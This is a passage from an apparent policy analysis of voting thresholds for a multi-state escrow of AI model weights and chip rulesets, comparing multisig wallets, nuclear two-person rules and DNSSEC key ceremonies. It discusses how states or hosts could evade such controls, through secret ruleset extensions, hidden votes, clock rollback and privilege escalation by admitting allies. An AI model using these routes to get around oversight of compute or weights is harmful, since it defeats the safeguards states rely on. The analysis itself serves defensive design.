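Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rulesets might last only a month, so that the approvers can correct mistakes quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI development became so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. But longer periods let an owner ignore new rules until the old ones expire, which they note can take up to three months with a three-month period. Very short periods would burden the people who run the chips.

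Expiry would also help if an escrow's host hid a vote to revoke an inference grant. The grant would still end on its original date, unless the host could turn back the machine's clock or restore its old records.

### Hostage-taking and secret extensions

If the current rules expired and every approver had to sign any extension or replacement, a single state could threaten to let every device lock by refusing to sign, and demand concessions in return for its signature. The threat would be worse if that state had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a smaller group to be able to extend the current rules.

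But they show that an extension that is easy to approve can undermine a unanimous decision. Suppose three states are the approvers, and any one of them can extend the current ruleset. New evidence of danger persuades all three to sign a stricter one. One state then secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset and keeps using it in some of its data centres. The chips there receive a valid extension and cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. That state needs only its own signature to evade a decision that all three signed, and it benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

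The simplest remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, but this makes hostage-taking easier. If two of three approvers must sign, a state that wants to cheat needs an accomplice, but any two states can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If an extension needs three of nine signatures, three states could secretly keep the old rules, and seven would have to refuse before the devices locked. Requiring seven signatures would mean that seven states had to cooperate to cheat, but only three had to refuse to lock the devices. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, because it could help a group of states win a fairer share of AI's benefits or stronger safety rules.

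Another remedy is for chips to prove remotely which ruleset they are running. A chip that had installed the new rules could not go back to the old ones. But a state could run some of its chips in a secret data centre and claim that they had been lost in transit. The other approvers would then want proof that nobody had signed an extension for the missing chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state can prove a signature exists simply by showing it, but proving that it never signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its signing key.

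Aarne and Petrie's third remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a separate guarantee processor. The processor would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and would not sign an extension that conflicted with a newer ruleset. They leave the details to further research. The method would fail if a state had kept a copy of its key outside the processor.

An escrow with a single enforcing machine would mostly avoid secret extensions, because no other machine would still be running the old rules once it had installed the new ones. With machines in several countries, a host could keep the new rules from reaching its own machine and secretly give it an extension of the old ones. The machines could check with one another before accepting an extension, but a host could then block a legitimate extension by cutting the connection.

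### A minimum that no vote can remove

Aarne and Petrie also consider ways to make a refusal less damaging. A device whose rules had expired could switch to a baseline ruleset instead of locking completely. The baseline would permanently allow small-scale computing, and perhaps running models the authorities had approved as safe. A state that withheld its signature would then have less bargaining power. If the baseline allowed most uses other than AI research and development, the approvers might not need a separate power to extend the rules. States might also accept majority voting more readily, since an outvoted state could fall back on the baseline.

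Alternatively, the approvers could welcome the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should have the consent of all the major parties. The veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips used for research and development, while chips that run finished models in critical systems stayed on the baseline.

A serious weakness of the baseline is that the approvers cannot force anyone to update it, so a chip's owner could keep exploiting any security flaw it contained. Petrie and colleagues also warn against permanently approving any model, because its dangers may become apparent only long after its release.

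For an escrow, the equivalent would be a small amount of inference that every member could use no matter what the others decided. That would address the fear of a sudden cut-off more directly than any voting threshold. But the members could then not suspend the model completely if it turned out to be dangerous.

### Rules about future rules

Members might also try to restrict what later votes can change. Aarne and Petrie think limits on future rulesets could make majority voting more acceptable, but they doubt anyone can write the most important limits precisely enough for a device to enforce. For example, a rule that future rulesets must not favour particular states is easy to understand but very hard to turn into code. Enforcing such limits would also require a bottom layer of software that nobody could update, so the designers would have to get it right the first time. Petrie and colleagues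 add that there is little guarantee the people with power over the rules would choose to limit that power.

A ratchet is a simpler kind of limit, under which the rules can change in only one direction. In Aarne and Petrie's version, they can only become more permissive. The approvers could achieve this by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. This protects owners against abusive new rules, but it also prevents the approvers from adding restrictions when they learn of a new danger, or from forcing owners to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could work if a major AI incident convinced governments to start with very strict rules, because governments could then allow more types of computing as they became confident that each was safe.

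To protect the weights, an escrow would need a ratchet in the opposite direction. The machine could reject any rule change that would let fewer than eight votes approve a release. A machine can check this, unlike fairness between states. However, the code that made this check would have to be impossible to replace, so any mistakes in it would be permanent. A fixed number would also not stop members from admitting allies until eight votes were easy to find. And if two of the nine states left without being replaced, the remaining seven could never approve a release.

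### Joint approval of training runs

Several proposals would have states jointly approve large training runs, which is closer to a vote on using an escrowed model. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could require approval from several states before a large run, or a time-limited operating licence before particular types of work. The licence might need signatures from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them.

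The number of states that must sign a licence also determines how easily the governments can stop the work. Aarne and Petrie note that if a licence from any one major state is enough to keep a chip working, the chip stops only if all of those states refuse. If every state must sign, any one of them can stop it. An action that must be renewed regularly therefore has one threshold for continuing and another for stopping, even if the members vote only on continuing.

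These ideas are at an early stage. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and places joint cryptographic approval of training runs in the lowest of four readiness categories. No prototype exists, and it is unclear how the parties would manage the keys, who would choose the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add and what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Ansari also finds that proposals to require several jurisdictions to agree before anyone could disable chips remotely exist as concepts but not as detailed designs.

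In an escrow, the best way to count a member's silence may depend on the action. Counting it as a refusal is safe in a vote to release the weights, because the members can vote again later, but it could cut off a state whose inference grant is due for renewal.

### What laboratories require for weights

AI companies already use approval rules for access to weights, but these apply to their own staff. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party control, in which an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic says it was following the practice of other security-conscious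 organisations.

Anthropic's requirements also vary somewhat by action. Some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure need additional reviews, while the company uses its AI model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic did not require this level of security to withstand state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

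*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 draft from a nonprofit task force, aims to protect AI companies against the most capable state attackers. It builds on an existing US government control that requires two people to approve sensitive actions. Each company would decide which actions need two approvals, with emphasis on those that involve its most capable models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian, a person who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. The draft recommends enforcing the rule technically, either by splitting a secret between people or by using software that waits for several approvals.

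The draft also warns that current AI chips do not prevent what it calls composition attacks, in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each authorized. Two people may approve every step and still not see what the steps achieve together. Members of an escrow could make the same mistake if they approved each request separately.

Both sets of rules bind people within one organisation, not states. The two approvers usually have the same employer and must obey the same government. A second approver inside Anthropic would not have prevented the suspension of June 2026. In an escrow, requiring two approvers could still protect each state's vote. If every government required two officials to sign before it voted, a release with a threshold of eight would need at least 16 signatures, and no single corrupt official could cast a state's vote. But the number of governments that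 must agree to the release would still be eight.

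## How do shared cryptocurrency wallets vary the threshold by action?

Shared cryptocurrency wallets have working rules that specify how many signatures each action needs, which the AI proposals mostly lack. In a multisignature wallet, several people each hold a signing key, and a transaction needs signatures from a set number of them. Many of these wallets are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together.

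Anyone can read a shared cryptocurrency wallet's rules, code enforces them, and thieves have a strong motive to find flaws. OpenZeppelin's *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a security firm's report on one twelve-member council, puts the assets the council guards at more than $14 billion. At that value, an attacker could spend $1 billion compromising each member and still profit.

### One threshold, with exceptions

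Safe is a widely used multisignature wallet. According to the Safe Foundation, each wallet stores a list of owners and a single threshold. When someone submits a transaction, the wallet checks that each signature is valid and comes from a current owner, then counts the signatures. The same threshold applies to making a payment, adding or removing an owner, and changing the threshold itself.

In a 3-of-5 wallet, any three owners can therefore change the rules as well as spend the money. Safe's *addOwnerWithThreshold* describes a command that adds an owner and resets the threshold in one step, so three owners could admit an outsider and let any single owner spend alone. This adds little danger, because the same three could already have taken all the money. A single threshold is crude, but it means owners can't get around the threshold for one action by using another that needs fewer approvals.

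A module can bypass a wallet's signature threshold. It is a separate program that can make transactions from the wallet under its own rules, without the owners' signatures. Safe's *What is a module?* describes a 3-of-5 wallet with a module that gives one administrator full control. The effective threshold for every action in that wallet is 1, although the wallet still displays 3. Owners enable a module with an ordinary vote, and the Safe Foundation warns that a malicious module can take over the wallet completely. A flawed module can also expose funds to theft. Crowdfund Insider reported a theft of about $3 million through a flawed third-party module.

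The one module that Safe officially supports is much narrower and lets the owners give someone an allowance, such as 100 USDC per day (one USDC is worth about a dollar). Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* explains that the recipient can spend up to the limit with no further signatures, and does not have to be an owner. A payment above the limit needs the wallet's normal threshold.

### Four schedules in use

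Some projects set different thresholds for different actions by using several wallets or a custom contract. Polygon and Arbitrum are networks that handle transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the blockchain they connect to. Each has a council that can replace the network's code. Olympus issues a cryptocurrency, and Relay moves payments between blockchains.

The published rules for these wallets are recent. Von Hessert's *2026 Polygon Protocol Council Membership Update* (2026) proposed replacing three members of Polygon's council but kept the thresholds and delays. L2BEAT is a site that monitors such networks, and the change log in its *Arbitrum One* runs to 28 September 2026. Olympus' *Multisigs* gives settings read from the blockchain on 4 November 2026. Relay describes its current deployment but gives no figures for a quorum or a supermajority.

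| Project | Action | Approvals | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | Routine change | 7 of 13 | Ten-day delay |
| Polygon | Emergency change | 10 of 13 | No delay |
| Arbitrum | Routine upgrade by the council | 9 of 12 | Delay of 17 days 8 hours |
| Arbitrum | Emergency upgrade | 9 of 12 | No delay |
| Arbitrum | Fee change | 4 of 6, in a separate wallet | Only within fixed limits |
| Olympus | Disabling parts of the system | 2 of 10 | Cannot move funds or re-enable anything |
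| Olympus | Broad powers on Ethereum | 4 of 8 | Signers mainly use hardware wallets |
| Relay | Suspending an approved withdrawer | Any 1 member | Restoring it takes a governance action |
| Relay | Changing the council's membership | Supermajority | None listed |

Polygon requires more approvals for emergency changes than for routine ones. The higher threshold makes sense because users have no time to react to an immediate change. Routine changes have a ten-day delay, so anyone who dislikes one can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

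*PIP-47*, by Gonzalez Juarez, Gonzalez de Chaves Garcia and colleagues, proposed running both routes from one contract. A member would mark each proposal as routine or emergency, and the contract would apply the matching threshold. But the council could also vote to change the contract's settings, and the published design does not reserve that vote for the emergency route. Seven members could lower the emergency threshold to 7, wait ten days, confirm the change, and then take any action immediately. A proposal keeps the settings in force when it was created, so the lower threshold would not apply to proposals already under way.

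Two separate wallets avoid the problem. When Gupta reported on an earlier change in the Polygon council's membership, the council still had a normal wallet and an emergency wallet, each with a counterpart on Polygon's own chain. Replacing four signers took four transactions, and PIP-47 was meant to remove that sort of inconvenience. However, the change to the emergency wallets needed 10 of 13 approvals, so seven members could not have rewritten those wallets' rules.

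Rzeszowski, Tomar and Rook (2024), in *PIP-54*, proposed dividing powers between Polygon's two wallets. Only the 10-of-13 wallet could replace the code of the contracts that control staking and transfers to and from Ethereum. The 7-of-13 wallet, with its delay, would manage operational roles in those contracts. Of these arrangements, this is closest to the draft schedule for nine states, because the number of approvals depends on what the members want to do and not only on how soon they want to do it.

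Giving the same group two thresholds can provide no more security than the lower one alone. Until 2024, Arbitrum's council could make delayed upgrades with 7 of 12 votes and immediate ones with 9 of 12. The 9-of-12 wallet was supposed to stop a malicious upgrade during the delay, but the same twelve people controlled both wallets. If seven of them backed the upgrade, only five were left to oppose it, too few for the nine votes needed to cancel it. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) concluded that the network's real security was 7 of 12, and Arbitrum's token holders voted to raise the lower threshold to 9.

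Nine members can now use either route. According to L2BEAT, they can also shorten the delay and cancel upgrades that the token holders have approved. A delay therefore gives no protection against nine colluding members. They could even cancel a vote to replace them before it took effect.

### Delays instead of signatures

A timelock is a fixed delay between the approval of an action and its execution. It can partly replace extra signatures, because it gives people who were not consulted a chance to object. Polygon's users can also protect themselves by withdrawing their money during the delay. Escrow members have no money to withdraw before the weights are released, so advance notice helps them only if they can stop the release.

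The Arbitrum case shows how many votes it should take to cancel an action. If m of n members approve an action, at most n − m oppose it, so cancelling it must take no more than n − m votes. Three states would therefore have to be able to cancel an action that needs six of nine, such as re-keying in the draft schedule.

Suppose instead that five states can approve a re-keying, which takes effect after ten days unless any two states cancel it. Two opponents can stop it, just as they could if it needed 8 of 9 approvals. But the re-keying can go ahead when two states are unreachable, whereas under the 8-of-9 rule their absence would block it.

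This is a risky way to approve a plaintext release, since the host of the enforcing machine could hide a cancellation until the delay had passed. Polygon's design uses a safer delay. Aragon, which built the contract, explains in its *Polygon Case Study* that seven members approve a routine change, wait ten days and then have to confirm it by a second vote. Under this rule, a release would not go ahead if nobody could reach the machine.

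A long delay can make a threshold of one acceptable. A 2026 proposal to Arbitrum's token holders, *Ratification of Security Council Election Process Improvements*, let a council member replace their own signing key without anyone else's approval. The replacement takes effect after 18 days, during which the council can veto it. L2BEAT records that Arbitrum adopted the change on 31 August 2026. An escrow could handle routine replacement of an official's key the same way.

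Delays also give defenders time to repair mistakes in the rules. In May 2026 Arbitrum's council learned that anyone could send a message that would stop the token holders' upgrades from taking effect. The message would have had to wait in a seven-day queue. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) records that the council fixed the flaw about 66 hours after the first alert. Reviewing the problem and preparing the fix took nearly all of that time, and collecting the signatures took only the last 40 minutes. This was one incident, with the signers already on alert and no attack under way, but it suggests that a high threshold may not be the main cause of delay in an emergency, at least when the members are individuals who do not need a government's permission to sign.

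### Limits on amount

A cap makes a low threshold tolerable by limiting what a small group can do. Safe's allowances work this way, and so does Arbitrum's 4-of-6 wallet. L2BEAT reports that the wallet's members can set the network's base fee only between 0.01 and 0.1 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency). The wallet cannot change the code that contains these limits, and after a set date anyone can remove the wallet's power over fees.

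The power to spend within a limit has to be separate from the power to change that limit. Sui, another blockchain, gives its developers one permit for withdrawing from an allowance and another for changing its settings, so a person who holds only the withdrawal permit cannot raise the limit.

Spending caps also have weaknesses. Safe notes that its limits control how much a person spends but not whom they pay. Owners can also give allowances to several people, and small allowances can add up to a large total. A reduced limit applies only after the owners sign and execute the change, so a thief who has taken over someone's allowance can keep using it until then.

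An escrow that limits the size of each inference grant would also need eight states to cap the total number of requests the machine answers each month. Otherwise, five states could get around the limit by approving more grants. A cap protects much less against release of the weights, because a recipient needs only one complete copy.

### Powers that can only stop things

Another way to justify a low threshold is to tightly limit what the signers can do. Olympus lets two of ten people switch off parts of its system, but not move funds, change settings or switch anything back on. These signers may keep their keys in ordinary software, because speed matters more here and a thief with two keys could only cause an interruption. Olympus's main wallet on Ethereum needs four of eight signers, most of whom keep their keys on dedicated devices.

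Relay goes further and lets any one council member suspend a withdrawer, a program permitted to authorise withdrawals. Relay currently routes withdrawals through one program, and if no other is approved, a single member's false alarm can halt all new withdrawals. Relay says its contract does not enforce a stricter threshold for restoring a withdrawer, so its governance would have to follow one voluntarily.

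Developers disagree about whether one signature should be enough to pause a smart contract. In an OpenZeppelin forum discussion, *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, supporters of one signature argued that a few seconds can matter during an attack. The person who opened the discussion preferred two signatures, with two signers always on call, because a pause at the least denies people service, and an attacker could time it to hurt a particular user. A second participant came to agree, provided that signers could approve a pause from anywhere at any time.

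Another participant suggested letting anyone on the list pause the system but requiring at least two signatures to resume it. If one member paused it maliciously, the others could restart it. But this protects users only if the others respond quickly, and the malicious member could pause it again unless the others also removed that member's power to pause. A guide to security councils that Lewellen co-wrote for OpenZeppelin gives a much more cautious example, in which a pause takes a simple majority and an upgrade takes a larger one. The guide also describes Compound, a lending system that lets a designated person or small group pause certain functions without a full vote.

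The right threshold depends partly on how much harm a pause can do. Wrongly pausing a trading system for an hour may cost users money, but an hour of theft could empty it. Members of an escrow would have to compare different harms, since they may depend on the model and also fear losing control of it.

The power to cancel is narrower than the power to pause because it affects only pending decisions. In 2026 ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for blockchain addresses, proposed a council in which five of eight members could cancel delayed proposals but do nothing else. Anyone could permanently switch off the previous council's power after two years and a week, and ENS DAO had to decide whether to renew it.

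OpenZeppelin considered limiting Arbitrum's council to vetoes too, but recommended against it for now. A corrupt veto-only council could obstruct upgrades but not steal funds, but an honest one could not fix a flaw while an attacker was exploiting it. Attackers might also submit so many proposals that the council missed a dangerous one. OpenZeppelin disclosed that it held a seat on the council whose powers it was assessing.

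### Thresholds that fall over time

A Bitcoin wallet's threshold can drop after a period of inactivity. Bitcoin's rules can check how long a sum has gone unspent, and a wallet can count a long enough wait in place of a signature. For example, a wallet might require any three of four conditions. The conditions are a signature from each of three owners and a wait of 12,960 blocks. Bitcoin records transactions in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes, so the wait is roughly 90 days. At first all three owners must sign, but after 90 days any two can spend the money.

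Such a rule keeps the money accessible if an owner dies or loses a key. If all the owners are still active, they can restart the 90-day period by sending the money back to their own wallet. Doing this before the period ends takes all three signatures, so if one owner refuses to sign, the threshold falls after 90 days.

Key shares cannot change their threshold as time passes, but an enforcing machine with a clock could. After a year of inactivity, it might add its own vote for release, so that seven states would be enough instead of eight. This would rescue an escrow in which two governments had collapsed or lost their keys, but it would also let seven states that wanted the weights get them by waiting.

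If restarting the clock took a full vote, as in Bitcoin, two states that opposed a release could not restart it, because they could never gather eight approvals. The machine could instead let any one state restart the clock with a signed message. A state that opposed a release could then keep the threshold at 8 for as long as its government existed to send these messages. The host could still interfere by blocking the messages or setting the machine's clock forward. A falling threshold would be less dangerous for inference than for release, because a grant of inference that the members come to regret will expire.

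Another remedy for inactivity is to remove the missing members. Lewellen and a coauthor describe in their guide a tool that Optimism, another network connected to Ethereum, uses to remove unresponsive council members while keeping the threshold at 75 percent of those who remain, so the number of signatures required falls as the council shrinks. If an escrow required at least 80 percent of its members to approve a release, nine member states would need 8 votes, and the seven left after two were removed would need 6. The escrow could then keep working after losing two members, but a coalition that wanted the weights would have a reason to get its opponents declared inactive.

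### Where the comparison fails

A thief can take only what a wallet contains, and the owners can sometimes get the money back. After a large theft from an investment fund called The DAO in 2016, most Ethereum users switched to a version of the ledger that reversed the theft. Councils can sometimes freeze stolen funds, as Arbitrum's did in April 2026. But even money can't always be recovered. OpenZeppelin warns that nobody could reverse a theft from the contract that holds Arbitrum's deposits in this way.

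The possible harm from released weights has no comparable limit, and no public ledger shows where the copies go. An escrow therefore can't weigh the harm from a slow vote against a maximum loss, as a council that guards money can.

Thresholds are also technically easier to enforce for wallets than for weights, because cryptocurrency exists only as entries in a ledger, and the computers that maintain the ledger can reject transactions that break the rules. The Safe Foundation notes that a Safe has no private key of its own. An escrow, by contrast, has a key that must stay secret, so it cannot store the key in a public program. It could count votes on a blockchain, where no host could hide them from the other members. But it would still need a machine to hold the key, and whoever hosts that machine could stop the result of the vote from reaching it.

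The thresholds are weaker evidence for escrowed weights than how wallets combine them with delays, caps and narrow powers. L2BEAT rates networks partly by whether their councils have at least eight members and a threshold of around 75 percent, and Arbitrum raised its lower threshold to 9 of 12 to keep its rating. For nine states, the same proportion would mean a threshold of 7, but the standard exists to protect depositors, most of whom can withdraw their money if they get enough notice.

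## What do two-person rules and key ceremonies show?

Armed forces and technical organisations shared control of dangerous things long before cryptocurrency existed. Nobody can undo a nuclear launch or a release of weights, so in that respect missile controls are a closer comparison than cryptocurrency wallets. The rules for missile crews and for the people who guard the internet's master signing key also require different numbers of people for different actions.

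### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, nobody is alone with the protected asset, and each person can tell when the other does something wrong. The U.S. Air Force's general instruction on nuclear weapon safety (2020) requires both people to be certified as reliable, to know the safety requirements of the task and to be able to promptly detect an incorrect or unauthorised act. A place where the rule applies is called a no-lone zone. Visitors who do not meet the requirements may enter only with two people who do.

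The requirement that the two people be able to recognise a wrong act was added later. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) contrasts the Air Force's rule with a 1979 report for the Navy, which required two people for access to nuclear material but did not require this ability.

An escrow could reach its threshold and still fail this test. Suppose eight states approve new code for the enforcing machine, but only one has engineers who can inspect it. The other seven signatures then show only that those governments trust that state.

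Computer systems often use a looser version called dual authorization, in which two people must approve a command but need not be together. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it as control AC-3(2) in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, and Thiergart and colleagues build on it in their draft rules for AI weights. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. States could rotate the officials who cast their votes, but the same nine governments would still instruct them.

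NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. The Air Force allows personnel to depart from the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security, but they must report having done so afterwards.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) lets a commander deviate from most rules in an emergency, but even then nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. An escrow could similarly let fewer members suspend the model or move the machine away from a fire, but still require eight approvals for a plaintext release, however urgent.

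### Split knowledge

Two people who follow a two-person rule may both know everything about the asset, whereas under split knowledge each person knows only part of a secret, so they don't have to watch each other. Key shares are a form of split knowledge. The U.S. Air Force also applies split knowledge to whole teams, so that two teammates who collude still lack the rest of the information.

Older ways of splitting a code between people were cruder than Shamir's scheme, in which a single share does not narrow the search for the secret at all. Pedersen describes a nuclear weapon lock with a five-digit code. One person set the first two digits, another set the last two, and both could see the middle one. If every digit could be anything from 0 to 9, knowing three of them left each person with only 100 codes to try instead of 100,000.

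Neither method protects against someone who controls both people. In 2004 a gang held hostage the families of two officials from the Northern Bank in Belfast. The officials, who both had keys to the vault, let the gang in to take £26.5 million. Pedersen also recounts the theft of gold from a train in 1855. The railway company kept the keys to the safe's two locks in London and Folkestone so that nobody could open it on the way, but the thieves obtained copies of both.

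An action can reach its threshold even if the people who approved it were coerced. A powerful state could threaten several smaller members of an escrow at once, as the gang threatened both bank officials. It might also steal shares from governments that guard them badly.

### How Minuteman crews launch and stop a missile

The Minuteman III is the United States' land-based nuclear missile. Five underground launch control centres share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and each centre has two officers on duty.

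Only the president can order a launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a launch centre that is now a historic site. Two officers checked that the order was genuine, took two keys from a locked safe and turned them at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

This sends only one launch vote. Wiese, an Air Force public affairs writer, writes in *The myth of the big red button* that a launch takes two votes from separate crews. At Delta One, the second vote could come from another launch centre or an airborne command centre. When both votes come from underground centres, at least four officers have to take part.

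A single crew can try to stop a launch because there is a separate command for doing so. If crews could only withhold their votes, four of the five would have to refuse, because any two could launch. The U.S. Air Force normally requires at least two centres to be able to monitor and inhibit each missile, and a crew that sees an unauthorised launch command must begin to inhibit it immediately.

A single launch vote starts a timer that must run for at least 30 minutes, so that crews in other centres have time to recognise the command and inhibit it. The published rules do not cover what happens when the timer runs out, but the delay would have little purpose unless a single vote could eventually take effect. Similarly, a power to cancel actions in an escrow would be useful only if every member learned of a pending action in time to cancel it.

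But Wiese reports that several centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, so a single crew does not have a final veto. The Air Force wants to prevent a rogue launch and also to stop a rogue crew from blocking a genuine order.

The rules also cover the case where only one centre can still monitor and inhibit a missile. That centre's launch panel may normally hold only the inhibit code, so the crew can stop a launch but not start one. Otherwise the missile must be locked in a safe position by hand. The Air Force allows exceptions at high levels of alert. If the centre then receives working launch panels, two full crews must be on duty there, and both must authenticate the order before either the enable or the launch command.

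The Minuteman approach is the reverse of a Bitcoin wallet whose threshold falls when owners stop responding. An escrow could use the Minuteman approach for release and the Bitcoin approach for inference. If three of the nine states lost contact, the remaining six could then keep running the model but could not release the weights.

The two-person requirement for launching missiles is a poor guide to how many people should have to approve a release of the weights. Missile crews check that the president has ordered a launch and then carry it out without judging whether it is wise, so one person makes the decision. The members of an escrow would each decide whether they wanted the release.

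### The key at the root of the internet

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and these signatures trace back to a single key for the root zone, the top level of the system. ICANN, a nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it.

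Normally four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony where it uses the key to sign the working keys for a coming quarter. *DNSSEC Information*, a page about the ceremonies, listed the 62nd for 12 August 2026, to sign the working keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two hardware security modules.

Each of ICANN's two sites has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community, and three of them must take part to activate a signing device. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each officer brings the key to a safe deposit box that holds credentials for the device. The officers also witness the ceremony and report to the public on how it went.

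Restoring the key from a backup takes more people. Under the arrangement dating from 2010, seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backup, and five of them must combine their shares.

| Action | People needed | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| Activating a signing device at one site | 3 of 7 crypto officers | 5 |
| Restoring the root key from its backup | 5 of 7 recovery share holders | 3 |

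The higher threshold suits the more powerful action. Crypto officers activate a device that signs without revealing its key, while the recovery shares can help recreate the key elsewhere. The draft schedule for nine states similarly distinguishes inference from release. The root key arrangement also gives the two powers to different people. An escrow could divide them this way within each government, with one ministry voting on inference and another holding the recovery share.

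Neither the officers nor the recovery share holders can act without ICANN, because the officers' credentials stay in its buildings and the recovery share holders do not have the encrypted backup. If the members of an escrow kept their own encrypted copies, they could use their recovery shares without this check.

ICANN also controls the rules. Its Policy Management Authority publishes the *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), which defines both roles. The volunteers approve uses of the key but not changes to their own powers. This keeps three crypto officers from voting themselves more authority, but the public has to trust ICANN with the rules.

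In April 2024 ICANN generated a new root key in devices from a different manufacturer because the old supplier was discontinuing its product. It planned to start signing with the new key in October 2026. The current edition of the practice statement dates from April 2025. An escrow would also have to replace its enforcing machine when it became obsolete, and whoever moved the key to the new machine could copy it.

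Requiring people to attend in person makes the ceremonies harder to fake but easier to disrupt. In February 2020 a safe failed to open, which delayed the ceremony by several days while a locksmith drilled it. Two months later, the pandemic kept crypto officers from travelling. Some sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff then signed enough material for nine months, instead of the usual three, in case the next ceremonies could not take place.

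IANA, which manages the root zone as part of ICANN, now has written plans for such problems. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate procedures for unavailable crypto officers, a lost key and a compromised key. For a compromised key, the procedure depends on whether crypto officers can attend in person.

If an escrow's members approved inference one quarter at a time, they could likewise approve extra months when they feared a meeting might not take place. But ICANN can replace a stolen root key, a remedy that would not help with stolen weights.

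### Key-management products

Commercial products also set a number of approvals for each operation. HashiCorp Vault, which companies use to store passwords and encryption keys, keeps its data encrypted, or sealed, until enough people enter their key shares. By default, Vault creates five shares and requires three to unseal the data.

| Operation in Vault | Approvals with default settings |
|---|---|
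| Unsealing, which makes the stored data usable | 3 of 5 share holders |
| Re-keying, which creates new shares | 3 of 5 share holders |
| Creating a root token, which gives unlimited access | 3 of 5 share holders |
| Sealing, which stops all access to the data | 1 operator with root privileges |

Sealing corresponds to suspension in an escrow. One operator can stop the system, but three share holders must return to restart it. The other three operations have the same threshold because they depend on the same shares. Three holders can change that threshold by re-keying, much as three owners of a 3-of-5 Safe wallet can change theirs.

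Once the share holders unseal Vault, it processes requests under its access policies without their further approval. In an escrow, an end date on each inference grant prevents such open-ended access.

Vault can instead obtain its unsealing key from a hardware security module or a cloud service. The holders then receive recovery keys, which let them authorise operations but cannot decrypt the data. If the unsealing key is permanently lost, so is the data, even if every holder agrees to recover it. The 8-of-9 recovery shares protect an escrow against the same loss.

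AWS CloudHSM, Amazon's rental service for hardware security modules, comes closer to the draft schedule. When creating a key, a customer can set one number of approvals for using it, for example to sign a document, and another for managing it, such as changing who may use it. The device also protects the approval rules for its administrators, so if an action needs three approvals, two administrators cannot lower the number to two.

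However, this protection covers only commands to the device. Someone with sufficient rights over the customer's Amazon account can delete the device through the account, without the approvals the device would require. The host of an escrow's machine has a similar power.

### When the members are states

Each of these systems has an owner with authority over the people who give approvals. The Secretary of Defense directs the Air Force's missile safety rules, so the Air Force cannot loosen them on its own. ICANN decides what its crypto officers may do, and a company that runs Vault can dismiss an employee who misuses a key share. The thresholds in these systems are a check on staff, and the owner can step in if staff collude or refuse to act.

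An escrow between states would have no owner, so nobody could dismiss five members who colluded or order two members to sign if they blocked every release. The threshold for rule changes therefore matters more in an escrow than in any of these systems, because rule changes would have to take the place of an owner's intervention.

Vetting is also much weaker between states. Wiese explains that the Air Force's reliability programme screens out both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. A government can vet the official who holds its signing key, but it cannot vet the policies of another government, which an election or a coup could change overnight. Two officers under the same military law both risk prison if they conspire, whereas two allied governments could conspire openly and face at most diplomatic or economic penalties.

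A threshold that works for employees may be too low for states, because five states in the same alliance may well share a motive for taking the weights, whereas two missile crews chosen by a duty roster are unlikely to share one for an unauthorised launch.

There is one partial precedent for a two-person rule across borders. At allied bases that store US nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force allows foreign nationals to join a two-person team if their country has an equivalent reliability programme. But when the allied pilot is the sole person vouching for entry, an American custodian must be present in the restricted areas until an authorised release. The precedent is only partial because the two countries share the guarding while the United States keeps custody, and members of an escrow would want to share custody too.

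They could still borrow the no-lone zone for the building that holds the enforcing machine. Nobody would enter without inspectors from at least two rival members, each trained to recognise tampering. The Air Force does not let a guard who controls entry form a team with someone inside the zone. Under the same rule, the host's guards could not count as the second inspector, and the host would need a rival's cooperation to open the machine without breaking the rule.

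## How can admitting members or re-keying undo a high threshold for release?

Guards and inspectors can protect the enforcing machine from break-ins, but a coalition might obtain the weights without breaking any rule. The draft schedule for nine states requires eight approvals for a plaintext release, but only six to re-key and five to admit a member. Five states could admit allies until the group had eight votes, and six could re-key to lower the number of approvals needed for release. Computer security specialists call this use of existing rights to gain new ones privilege escalation.

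The draft ranks actions by how hard they are to reverse, which ignores what an action allows a coalition to do next.

### The action graph

An action's effective threshold is the size of the smallest coalition that can reach it by any permitted steps. To find it, the founders can draw each action as a point, with an arrow from one action to another if a coalition that can take the first can then take the second without anyone else's approval.

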